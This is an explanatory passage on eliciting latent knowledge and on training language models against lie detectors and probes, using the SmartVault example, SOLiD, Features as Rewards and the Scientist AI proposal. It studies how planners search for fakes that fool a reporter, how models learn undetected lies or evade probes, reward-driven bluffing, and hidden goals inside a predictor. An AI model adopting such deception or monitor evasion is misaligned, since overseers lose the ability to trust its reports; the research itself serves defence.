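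Everitt and Hutter make the same point mathematically. They divide the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position of the chess pieces, and the state of the sensors. They prove that an agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to delude itself, because the state of the sensors drops out of its expected utility. But a utility function that takes the whole state as input can still reward delusion, as in their example of a function equal to whatever reward the sensor shows after tampering.

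They also prove a result for utility functions that are only approximately right. If tampering can never change the utility of an inner state by more than ε, an agent's expected utility for any action is within ε of what it would be if the sensors worked normally. With an ε of 0.05, a stolen diamond can never score above 0.05, however good the fake. This limit has to hold for every possible fake. A reporter that detects 99% of fakes and gives the rest a score of 1 has an ε of 1, so the result provides no protection.

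### How often a reporter has to catch a fake

Whether 99% is good enough depends on what the planner knows when it chooses. Keep the same payoffs, and suppose a fake that the reporter detects pays nothing but still costs 0.1. If the reporter catches a fake with probability q, its expected score is

(1 − q) × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 − q

Guarding the diamond scores 0.7, so a single fake has a higher expected score only when q, the chance that the reporter catches it, is below 0.2. A planner that could try only one fake, and had to choose it without knowing what the reporter would answer, would do better to guard the diamond even if the reporter caught only 30% of fakes. At 99% detection, the fake's expected score is −0.09.

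The SmartVault's planner doesn't have to commit blindly. It gets the reporter's answer for each candidate plan before it acts, and can discard every fake that the reporter would catch. Suppose it tries 500 fakes and the reporter catches each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that it catches all of them is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the planner finds at least one that passes with probability

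1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

It then carries out that fake for a score of 0.9 instead of guarding the diamond for 0.7. The fakes it discards don't lower its score, because it never carries them out. Even if each check lowered the score, another would be worthwhile as long as the penalty was less than 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, the chance of success multiplied by the gain.

A better reporter helps, but more search can cancel out the improvement:

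| Fakes the planner tries | Chance that one passes at 99% detection | Chance that one passes at 99.99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 4.9% |
| 50,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% |

If a reporter misses one-hundredth as many fakes but the planner tries a hundred times as many, the protection is about the same. High accuracy on a test set is therefore reassuring only if it is high enough for the amount of searching the planner does.

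### What independence adds

The 99.3% figure depends heavily on assuming that the reporter's mistakes on different fakes are independent. If the 500 fakes are small variations on one photograph, the reporter may catch all of them or none. The chance that at least one passes is then only 1%, the same as for a single fake. If there are ten independent kinds of fake with 50 near-copies of each, the chance is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. At the other extreme, the reporter's mistakes could be spread out so that exactly one fake in every group of 100 passes, and a planner that tried a whole group would be certain to find it. So if the reporter catches each fake with 99% probability, the chance that at least one of the 500 passes could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

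Whether the calculation applies depends on where the 1% comes from. Suppose developers think there is a 99% chance that their reporter is a perfect direct translator and a 1% chance that it is a human simulator that all of these fakes would fool. Trying more fakes doesn't raise the overall risk above 1%, but if the reporter is a simulator, the first fake works. Suppose instead that they know the reporter has scattered errors that let 1% of all possible fakes pass. If the planner draws fakes at random from this large collection, its attempts are independent and the calculation applies. Real reporters could have both problems.

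A planner can also do better than random search. If the reporter gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, the planner can keep the fake with the highest probability of passing and try variations on it. The attempts are then far from independent, but this kind of dependence helps the planner, because it can use the result of each attempt to choose the next.

Developers could keep a second reporter out of the search and use it only to check the plan the planner chooses. If each reporter caught 99% of fakes and their errors were independent, the second would catch 99% of the fakes that passed the first. But reporters trained on the same human answers might share many errors. If the developers restart the search whenever the second reporter rejects a plan, that reporter becomes part of the search. Even with independent errors, if the planner kept proposing new fakes, one would pass the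 second reporter after about 100 proposals on average.

Making fakes harder to produce works differently, because it lowers the score of even a fake that is certain to pass. If faking took 0.4 off the score instead of 0.1, such a fake would score only 0.6, and guarding would still score higher, at 0.7. No amount of search would change this unless it found a fake with a smaller deduction or the deduction for guarding also rose. Extra cameras can therefore still be useful alongside a reporter, because they can make a convincing fake harder to produce.

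## What happens when a model is trained against its reporter

A planner can search for plans that a reporter misjudges, but the search doesn't change the reporter or the model that the reporter reads. Rewarding the model for favourable reports does change it, because each round of training moves its parameters in whatever direction makes the reports more favourable. Developers who only read the reports can learn something about the model from a bad one without changing the model.

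This can happen even if the model has no aims of its own. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to plan to tamper with its predictive model, but training can change that model whatever the agent plans. In the SmartVault, developers can avoid the problem by training the predictor on footage alone and using the reports only to score plans. A language model uses one set of parameters to represent the facts, choose an answer and write it, so training on reports about its answers can affect all three.

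### Honesty and evasion

Training a model against its reporter can make the reports more favourable in two ways. The model may become honest, meaning it stops giving deceptive answers and the reporter has less to flag, or evasive, meaning it keeps deceiving people but the reporter no longer flags the deception. Evasion can happen because the model's behaviour changes and it switches to falsehoods that the reporter misses, or because its representations change and the same falsehood produces different activations, which the reporter doesn't detect.

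A drop in flagged answers after training can mean that the model deceives less or that the detector misses more. Suppose a model gives 300 deceptive answers in 1,000, and a lie detector flags 270 of them. After training, the detector flags only 9 in 1,000. If it still catches 90% of deceptive answers, 10 remain. But all 300 may remain, with the detector now catching 3% of them. To find out, someone has to check the answers without the detector.

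Training can produce models that escape internal monitors, according to earlier work reviewed in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026). The experiments below help show when training leads to honesty instead.

### What training can change

A frozen reader stays the same while the model changes. Developers can apply it to the trained model's activations, or they can keep a frozen copy of the original model, run it on the trained model's answers, and read the copy's activations. In the second case, training can change only the text the copy processes, not how the copy represents it. But the copy lacks anything the trained model has learned since. In the SmartVault, a copy of an early predictor might not recognise a theft that the later one would.

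Developers can instead retrain the reader as the model changes, using answers they know to be true or false. This helps if a concept has moved to a different place in the activations. But if developers use each new reader's output as the reward in the next round of training, the model can adapt to each reader in turn.

A model doesn't always need a new reader after fine-tuning. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, a 2026 study of models fine-tuned to play 30 characters, compared a truth probe from the original model with new probes trained on the fine-tuned models. For the Darwin character, the old and new probes ranked 14,400 statements almost identically (rank correlation 0.99). But these models weren't rewarded for changing what a probe would read, so the result covers only drift from ordinary fine-tuning.

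One way to use the reader's output in training is to let gradients pass through the reader. If the reader is a probe, developers could calculate how each of the model's parameters affects the activations it reads, and therefore its score, then adjust the parameters to make that score more favourable. This gives training a way to alter the activations even where the answer stays the same.

Using the reader's output only as a reward gives the training process much less information. The model writes several answers, the reader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, training favours the first two because they score above the average of 0.5. The scores don't specify which activations to change. Training may still shift them as a side effect, and if the reader uses the trained model's own activations, some of these shifts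 may make the reader's reports less accurate.

In *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), Hollinsworth and colleagues studied deception probes placed directly in the reinforcement learning loop. They report that this too can lead to evasion, but that a strong enough penalty for moving away from the starting model, or enough weight on the probe's penalty, prevents it.

### A lie detector for the people who label

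Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a less direct method, in which the detector affects only the labels:

1. Expensive, careful labellers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and developers train a probe on these answers.
2. Cheap labellers, who can miss a lie, judge the remaining answers. If the probe flags an answer, an expensive labeller reviews it.
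3. Developers train the model on the resulting preferences.

This method is called Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). Its dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. In each one, an AI assistant is given some background facts, including an awkward one, and a user's question. The example also includes a truthful answer and a deceptive one. The probe was trained on 5% of the examples and read the middle layer of the model, usually Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

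The researchers simulated the labellers by giving a truthful answer a reward of 1, a lie that passes the detector 2, and a flagged lie −1. The probability that a labeller prefers the truthful answer is

e^R_t / (e^R_t + e^R_d)

where R_t and R_d are the rewards for the truthful and deceptive answers. Labellers therefore prefer a lie that passes about 73% of the time, and a flagged lie about 12% of the time.

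Let q be the share of lies that the detector catches, known as its true positive rate. A lie chosen without regard to the detector has an average reward of

2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q

A lie earns 2 if the detector misses it and −1 if the detector catches it, which happens with probability q. On average, lying beats the truthful answer's reward of 1 only if q is below one third. At q = 0.7, a lie earns −0.1 on average. But a model that has learned which lies the detector misses can earn 2 every time, however rare those lies are. Cundy and Gleave accept that their method doesn't remove the incentive to lie, since the best strategy is still to tell those lies.

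Whether a model finds this strategy depends partly on the training algorithm. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, and a separate reward model trained on the labellers' preferences scores them. Training then reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on fixed pairs of answers, so the model never tries out answers of its own.

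With GRPO, the share of deceptive answers rose above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 75% of lies. Indiscriminate lying wouldn't have paid at most of the detection rates tested, so these models had apparently learned to favour lies that pass. With DPO, deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates, and rose roughly as it would if the model had simply copied how often labellers preferred lies. Three of the trained models illustrate the difference:

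| Algorithm | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also helped. GRPO subtracts a penalty, β × D_KL, from the reward, where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the trained model's answer probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as β increased. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

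The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model then had too few examples of successful lies to learn to reward them. This is a fragile reason for honesty, because a better reward model might still learn to do so. In a further test, a more powerful reward model did generally lead to more deception at the same detection rate.

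### From 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

It was unclear how this method would work on larger models, because their activations might make lies easier to detect, but their reward models might also learn more from the few lies that pass. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested five Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 600 million to 32 billion. They used the same rewards and dataset, with detectors set to catch between 60% and 99% of lies. They trained the models with an algorithm similar to GRPO, and an automatic controller adjusted the penalty to keep the KL divergence near 0.15 at every size.

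GPT-4o, given the background facts, judged whether the trained models' answers to 200 new prompts were deceptive. Its judgements matched a human's on 86% of a sample of 50 answers. The main measure was undetected deception, the share of all answers that were deceptive but the detector did not flag. The detector flagged an answer only if it put the probability of deception above 99.9%.

When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, undetected deception was 34% for the smallest Llama model and 14% for the largest. This decline with model size was robust for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. For Qwen, it was clear when the detector caught 90% or 99% of lies, but not when it caught 70% or fewer. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, the larger Llama models also had less undetected deception after reinforcement learning than before it.

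Part of the trend comes from the starting models rather than the detector. Larger models were already less deceptive before this stage, and the KL penalty kept them near that starting point. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the effect of the starting model's deception and the effect of the reward model's preference for undetected lies. With weaker detectors, larger reward models learned a stronger preference for undetected lies, as the researchers had feared, but the better starting models offset this.

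The detector read a frozen copy of the original model. To check whether this made the results look better than they were, the researchers retrained the detector on activations from the trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The measured rates of undetected deception changed by no more than the variation between runs. Because the detector had influenced only the labels, the training had put no direct pressure on those activations.

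SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper version of the method, gives every flagged answer a reward of −1 instead of sending it to an expensive labeller. It worked about as well, with roughly 10–20% undetected deception when the detector caught at least 90% of lies. This version penalises truthful answers that the detector flags by mistake, but these false alarms were rare on the original dataset. The detector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged only 10.3% of truthful answers even when it caught every lie.

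False alarms became much more common when the detector was trained on different data. One detector was trained on MASK, a set of 1,000 examples in which a prompt pressures a model to lie. On DolusChat, its undetected deception rates were close to the original detector's at high detection rates, but it flagged more than 30% of Qwen models' truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies. A detector trained on other models' answers also transferred badly to a model's own answers, flagging more than half of the truthful ones in some of these tests.

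### Instructed lies and spontaneous lies

A detector can also have a high detection rate while missing most lies of one kind. To collect deceptive answers from the models themselves, Hollinsworth and colleagues often instructed them to deceive, but some deceptive answers appeared without that instruction. These spontaneous answers made up 271 of the 2,979 deceptive answers in the test set for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 122 of 2,928 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

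The researchers compared each deceptive answer with a truthful answer to the same prompt. For instructed lies, the deceptive answer got the higher lie score in 90–100% of pairs, depending on the model and detector. For spontaneous lies, the figure was only 53–72%, compared with 50% for guessing. At the threshold they used, the detector flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

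The overall detection rate would barely reflect this. If a detector caught all 2,708 of the smaller model's instructed lies and 9% of its 271 spontaneous ones, it would still catch about 92% of the total. Under SOLiD's rewards, a spontaneous lie with a 9% chance of detection would receive an average reward of 2 − 3 × 0.09 = 1.73, compared with 1 for a truthful answer. Training would therefore encourage such lies if cheap labellers preferred them as strongly as the simulation assumes.

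Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken. The spontaneous lies were subtle and relied on omissions, euphemisms or invented details. In one case, an assistant had to report a security breach in a diplomatic convoy. In the answer labelled deceptive, the assistant claimed that the journey had passed without incident and then described the breach. The detector gave it a lower lie score than the truthful answer, 0.10 against 0.21, but it is debatable how much this answer would deceive anyone. The researchers also note that spontaneous lies come from an unusual selection of prompts, so they compared answers to the same prompt.

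A detector trained on deliberate, obvious lies may be better at recognising that a model intends to follow an instruction to deceive than at recognising a misleading answer. Developers who want to reward honesty need examples of the deception they expect to arise in training, and these are harder to collect and label than obvious lies.

### Internal features as a reward for accuracy

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes more directly, as part of the reward in reinforcement learning. They wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT, a language model from Google, to produce fewer hallucinations, which are false claims presented as fact. The method works as follows:

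1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
2. If a claim looks doubtful, the model must decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Another probe scores the retraction or correction. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, which the original model supplies.

The probes learned from labels produced by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web. During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The researchers estimate that the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini as the judge, compared with about $3,800 with the probes.

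The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Of these 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims and 13 from retracting or correcting claims. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Even without training, the original model with the same monitoring probes and inserted corrections achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained model reached without inserting them. Much of the benefit therefore came from reading the model and acting on the result.

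Prasad and colleagues found little sign of evasion. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't improved by making fewer claims. The reward probes also worked about as well on its activations as on the original model's. Gemini judged the final results instead of the probes, but it had also supplied the probes' training labels. The probes and the evaluation could therefore share some errors, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

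They conclude that, in this case, the model found it easier to learn to be accurate than to evade the probe, but accept that more training could change this. The task was also easier than SOLiD's in that no labeller preferred false claims, so a false claim could receive a higher reward than a true one only if the probe made a mistake.

### Whether to train on the reports

Developers who keep a reporter out of training can use it to find out whether the training worked. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that training has made a model deceptive. Their reporter raises an alarm for 90% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If it stays silent, the chance that the model is deceptive falls to

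0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

If the developers had instead trained the model until this reporter stopped flagging it, the reporter would give the same result whether the model had become honest or evasive. The chance would still be 50%, and the developers could no longer use the reporter to check.

A separate reporter can also help developers diagnose a bad reward. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on logic puzzles to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A model received a reward of b for claiming without proof that the statement follows. It received r for claiming that the statement doesn't follow, but only if a program accepted the supporting evidence. If the program accepts this evidence with probability p, the honest answer to a statement that doesn't follow receives pr on average, while the bluff always receives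 b.

When pr was too far below b, the models learned to bluff. On puzzles with proofs two levels deep, the truth could still be recovered with a linear probe fitted before this training. The models still had the relevant knowledge, so the problem was what the reward encouraged them to say.

Developers who discover this can correct the rewards without training on the probe. On these puzzles p started at 0.77, so r has to be more than about 1.3 times b for honesty to earn more reward on average. None of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs above that threshold ended in bluffing. But in a related task about computer programs, raising r too far, to a pr/b ratio of 3, led two models to call about half of the correct programs buggy. This remedy also requires a program that can check honest answers, which the SmartVault's owner doesn't have.

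The case for training on reports is strongest where the alternative is to reward whatever fools people. Without a detector, SOLiD's cheap labellers would prefer lies to the truth 73% of the time. Leaving the reporter out of training would keep it independent but would not remove this incentive to deceive. Cundy and Gleave also expect developers to adopt similar methods because they save money. Even showing labellers the detector's warnings amounts to training on the detector, since it changes which answers they reward.

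Developers can use one reporter to help with labels and keep another for checking, trained on different data and preferably using a different method. Cundy and Gleave recommend such separate monitoring, along with detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, algorithms that don't let the model explore, and a strong penalty for moving away from an honest reference model. If developers discard models that fail the separate check and train new ones, they select for models that pass it. But rejecting a handful of models applies far less pressure than using a detector to shape the rewards for 220,000 answers, roughly the number in one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' training runs.

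The case for training on reports is weaker for latent knowledge. DolusChat's prompts contain the facts that the answers conceal, and Gemini could look up many of Gemma's claims, so the researchers could tell honesty from evasion without the probes. If the SmartVault reporter's answers became more favourable after training, nobody could check whether the diamond was safer or the reports had become less accurate. Developers could test the training on cases where they know the facts but the labellers don't, but they would still be assuming that it has the same effect on questions whose answers nobody knows. For those questions, it is safer to leave the predictor and at least one reporter out of this training.

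## When the predictor itself may have a stake in the answer

Keeping a reporter's answers out of training doesn't guarantee that the predictor only forecasts. Training on footage rewards accurate forecasts however the network produces them, and a powerful network might produce them by running its own learning or planning processes. Such a process could have a goal, and the answers people get from the predictor might then affect whether the process achieves it.

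### Learners and planners inside the predictor

Christiano and colleagues discuss this difficulty in an appendix on "learned optimizers". They think some reasoning inside a predictor poses no new problem. If the predictor works through logical deductions, for example, a reporter can still learn what the terms mean and translate them. A process that builds new models is harder to handle, because these models can contain knowledge of their own.

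Suppose the SmartVault's predictor works out which objects are in the room, then trains a small model to simulate how they move. The small model might represent that the diamond has rolled into a drain, using variables that exist only for this forecast. To read them, the reporter would have to learn a new inner reporter for each forecast. It could use whatever method the developers had used to get honest answers from the outer predictor, or it could use ordinary gradient descent to find an inner reporter that answers as people would, which Christiano and colleagues call a "meta-human-simulator". Developers would do the extra work the honest method requires because they want the truth, but training that only lowers the reporter's loss may never favour that work.

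The predictor might also plan its own calculations, using a kind of scratchpad and an inner model to choose the ones that give the most accurate forecast. The goal of this planning is low training loss, and the process may be able to tell whether a situation could have appeared in training. Christiano and colleagues think its answers could be badly wrong in situations that could not have appeared there. One such situation might be a theft that no person could detect, because careful developers would have left it out of the labelled data.

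A predictor with a goal about the vault would be worse. If it favoured the thief, it could report that the diamond was safe, or represent the theft in a form that the reporter couldn't translate. The case for belief-based rewards doesn't cover this, because it addresses a planner's reasons to interfere with the predictor, not the predictor's own aims.

The tentative remedy is to apply elicitation again, this time to the inner process. One version extends imitative generalisation:

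1. Developers train a model to find the inner learner and show it to people.
2. People use their elicitation method on the inner learner, as they did on the outer predictor.
3. They use what they find to label questions they couldn't otherwise answer, and train the outer reporter on these labels.

In another version, the model provides a certificate for its inner reporter. If developers trust a reporter partly because it is the fastest function that answers a wide range of questions well, the model could show that it chose its inner reporter by the same test.

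Both versions need an elicitation method that already works on an ordinary predictor, so Christiano and colleagues put the problem aside until they had one. The repetition may also leave developers with two smaller elicitation problems instead of one. If the planner runs a learning algorithm on its scratchpad, knowledge can build up both in the inner model and in that algorithm.

### Separating claims from facts

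Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent the predictor from acquiring a stake. They trace hidden goals to two features of ordinary training. Language models learn to imitate people, whose writing expresses human drives, and further training rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. Their proposed system, the Scientist AI, would avoid both, and its predictor could forecast what a liar will do without lying itself.

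The predictor assigns probabilities to statements that are either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, so the system would store it as a statement that a particular person said "Hello!" Most of the training data would take this form, with a record of who made each claim, where and when. Only direct measurements, computation results and proven statements would be entered as facts. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the predictor learns that the website made the claim. People can separately ask whether the Earth is flat, using the same plain form as the facts in the data.

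The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each statement given a fixed dataset and a prior. The prior is a set of starting probabilities for different causal models of the world, and it favours models with short descriptions. Suppose that, before anyone reads the guard's log, the probability that the diamond is in the vault is 0.9. The guard only looks at the screen, so he writes "the diamond is safe" 99% of the time when it is there and 60% of the time when it isn't. Once this entry is in the data, it is certain that the guard made the claim, but the probability that the diamond is there is

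0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 0.94

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers approximate this posterior and don't depend on the effects they will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or the computation too short.

Human claims make up most of the data, so the predictor could learn to treat "the diamond is safe" as another way of saying "people would claim that the diamond is safe". To prevent this, training has to include the truth of each claim among the possible explanations for the record that contains it. One fact can explain many claims by different people, along with measurements and other evidence, so Bengio and colleagues expect the factual meaning to give the more compact explanation.

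This resembles the complexity penalty that Christiano and colleagues tried, which failed when translating the predictor's concepts took longer to describe than imitating people. A shared language makes the factual reading easier to learn, but it doesn't show that this reading always has the shorter description. Bengio and colleagues list that claim as an assumption and say developers should test it on any real system.

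### Training that ignores the effects of answers

The second safeguard is consequence-invariant training. Developers may not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens, or what they expect to happen, when people receive its answers. This also applies to choosing among saved versions. If developers released several versions and kept the most accurate one, a version that publicly predicted that a robbery would happen on Friday might attract thieves, make its own forecast come true and be kept.

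The predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers. It treats each released answer as an action that changes the future but gives no new evidence about the past. If developers later observe the effects, they can add them as ordinary records to the dataset for a new training run.

Bengio and colleagues also define the idea mathematically. They consider exchanges of future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and require training to treat a predictor and its exchanged version alike. In a simplified form of their example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and publishing a high probability of "up" makes an upward move more likely. To steer the number to 3 from any starting point, a predictor would have to favour "up" at both 2 and −2. But exchanging up and down also exchanges 2 and −2, so a predictor that is unchanged by the exchange and favours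 "up" at 2 must favour "down" at −2. It therefore can't steer to 3 from both places. It could still steer to 0, because the exchange doesn't change 0.

The exact posterior always has this symmetry, but a partly trained predictor may break it through ordinary errors. The requirement therefore applies to the training process, and outsiders would find it hard to verify from the predictor's answers alone.

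### From a question to a refusal

Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, decides which answers to release. It uses the predictor as a guardrail by asking how likely a specified harm is if it releases an answer. People describe the harm in advance, for instance as "someone steals the diamond this week". Suppose a visitor who claims to be an engineer asks how likely the vault's door is to fail in tonight's power cut. With invented numbers, the system would handle the question like this:

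1. It records the visitor's job as a claim, not a fact.
2. The Explainer, a trained model that proposes statements relevant to a question, suggests "the backup battery is flat". The predictor gives this a probability of 0.3. It gives the door a 0.95 chance of failing if the battery is flat and a 0.05 chance if it isn't, so its answer is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32.
3. The scaffold checks that 0.32 would still be the predictor's forecast after the answer's release. If the owner would read it and replace the battery, the right answer would be lower. Here there is no time to replace it.
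4. The scaffold asks for the probability of a theft if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. The predictor gives 0.04 and 0.01.
5. The scaffold converts these to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives −3.18 and −4.60. Releasing the answer would add 1.42. If the developers have set the limit at 0.5, the scaffold refuses to answer.

If the owner had asked the same question, the probability of theft might have risen only from 0.01 to 0.012. That adds 0.18 to the log-odds, so the scaffold would release the answer.

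The predictor acts as a human-value reporter in step 4. It is asked about something people care about, and it answers from its model of what would happen, not from what an overseer would see. It doesn't have to judge how bad theft is, because people make that judgement when they choose the harm and the limit. If their description is ambiguous, an honest predictor spreads its probability over the possible meanings, so a dangerous meaning raises its estimate of harm.

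Bengio and colleagues admit that a description of harm able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They say theirs doesn't have to be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis, and never serves as a training goal. This argument is weaker if the scaffold uses the guardrail to check actions proposed by an untrusted agent, because the agent could search for a harmful action that the description doesn't cover or the predictor misjudges. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of such agents, and questions designed to mislead the predictor, for other work.

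The guardrail also assumes that refusing to answer is safe, which may be false if the question is how to put out a fire. And small risks can accumulate. Ten answers that each add 0.4 to the log-odds would all pass a limit of 0.5, but if the increases added up, they would raise a 1% risk to about 36%. Developers therefore need a separate limit on the combined risk from everything the system releases.

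### The safety bound

Even without a reward for harmful effects, training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, with the guardrail in place, its answers would together raise the log-odds of the harm above a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They group all possible predictors into bands with a similar training loss and prove that

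chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. C is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. If at most one in a billion predictors in each band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

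The proof is short because every trained predictor falls into some band. The main question is whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training favours harmful predictors, as long as nobody chose the prior or the data to cause harm. They expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many errors that fit together.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They say this figure is only an illustration and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The example is much less reassuring if the errors share a cause. A predictor that took "harm" to mean "harm that people would notice" could make thousands of matching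 errors from one misreading. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a systematic misreading would be dangerous, and they rely on it being rare and on training not favouring it. They also accept that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the training loss barely penalises the errors that lead to harm.

Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and look for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

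The bound also measures harm by the posterior, not by what would really happen. If the dataset contains no evidence of some danger, even a perfect predictor may fail to predict it. The bound doesn't cover misuse by people or harm from scattered honest mistakes either.

### Knowledge that never reaches words

Bengio and colleagues discuss eliciting latent knowledge as an objection to their argument. They reply that the Explainer makes much of the predictor's reasoning visible, because its explanation must include the statements the predictor relies on. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and these probabilities determine the answer. In the door example, an auditor could see that the answer depended on the battery. An explanation that sounded plausible but didn't support its conclusion would make the probabilities inconsistent, and training would penalise it.

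This covers only what the predictor can express in words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that other internal representations "could, in principle, contain beliefs not expressible as SAI statements", where SAI stands for Scientist AI. A planner hidden in the network might use such representations while the Explainer gave innocent explanations. Such a planner would be the learned optimiser described earlier, and the proposal has no method for reading it.

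They argue that either the explanations would reveal the hidden planner or the predictor would have to underestimate harm repeatedly, which is unlikely under the bound. On this view, the guarantee doesn't require a full solution to the elicitation problem. Suppose the network represents a theft through the undiscovered property of transistors but gives theft a lower probability than the data supports. That answer is an error and counts towards the loss. But people can't detect the error by checking the answer, so the argument depends on training having made such errors rare where nobody can check.

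### Whether the impossibility theorem applies

Friedl and colleagues extend their impossibility theorem to the Scientist AI as proposed in 2025, not to the training process described in 2026. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both papers. A predictor without goals would still be subject to the theorem if developers trained it on an evaluator's verdicts.

The two results are compatible because they rest on different premises. The theorem covers training that rewards agreement with an evaluator, and it rules out only a guarantee of honesty. Bengio and colleagues instead assume a loss that reaches zero only when the predictor matches the posterior on every question in a fixed collection, including questions nobody can check. They conclude only that a dangerous predictor is unlikely.

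Their loss still depends only on the probabilities the predictor gives, not on the network's internals. They avoid the theorem by assuming that this loss separates honest answers from imitation even where people can't, so their approach depends on whether anyone can build such a loss from real data.

In an example from Friedl and colleagues, a model learns from an engineer's verdicts on whether pieces of code are correct, and is then given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. In the Scientist AI's data, the verdicts would be claims and the results of running the code would be facts. If some of those results expose faults that the engineer missed, "the code is correct" can't simply mean "the engineer approves". But if nothing in the data exposes a certain kind of fault, both meanings may explain the data equally well.

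Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to remain uncertain between the two meanings in that case, so that the guardrail can be cautious. They assume, but don't prove, that enough data and computation will produce this uncertainty. The impossibility theorem doesn't address this issue because it assumes that questions have a clear, shared meaning.

### What exists so far

The 2026 proposal is theoretical and reports no experiments. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting raw text into claims and facts must achieve, but don't provide a finished algorithm. They also don't settle how to approximate the posterior efficiently with reliable estimates of uncertainty. They suggest that retraining an existing language model with their objective and data could provide early evidence, although their design doesn't start from one.

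LawZero (2026), the Montreal organisation where Bengio and many of his co-authors work, announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources. LawZero plans to use them to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale.

Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of whether a trained predictor understands the difference between claims and facts. Researchers could ask pairs of questions that differ only in whether they concern a claim or the fact itself, and check that the answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. A human simulator might pass the consistency checks, because people's beliefs are often consistent. A harder test would use cases where people confidently believe something false. Researchers would keep the evidence against the belief out of the claims in the training data, so that the predictor could infer the truth only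 from measurements.
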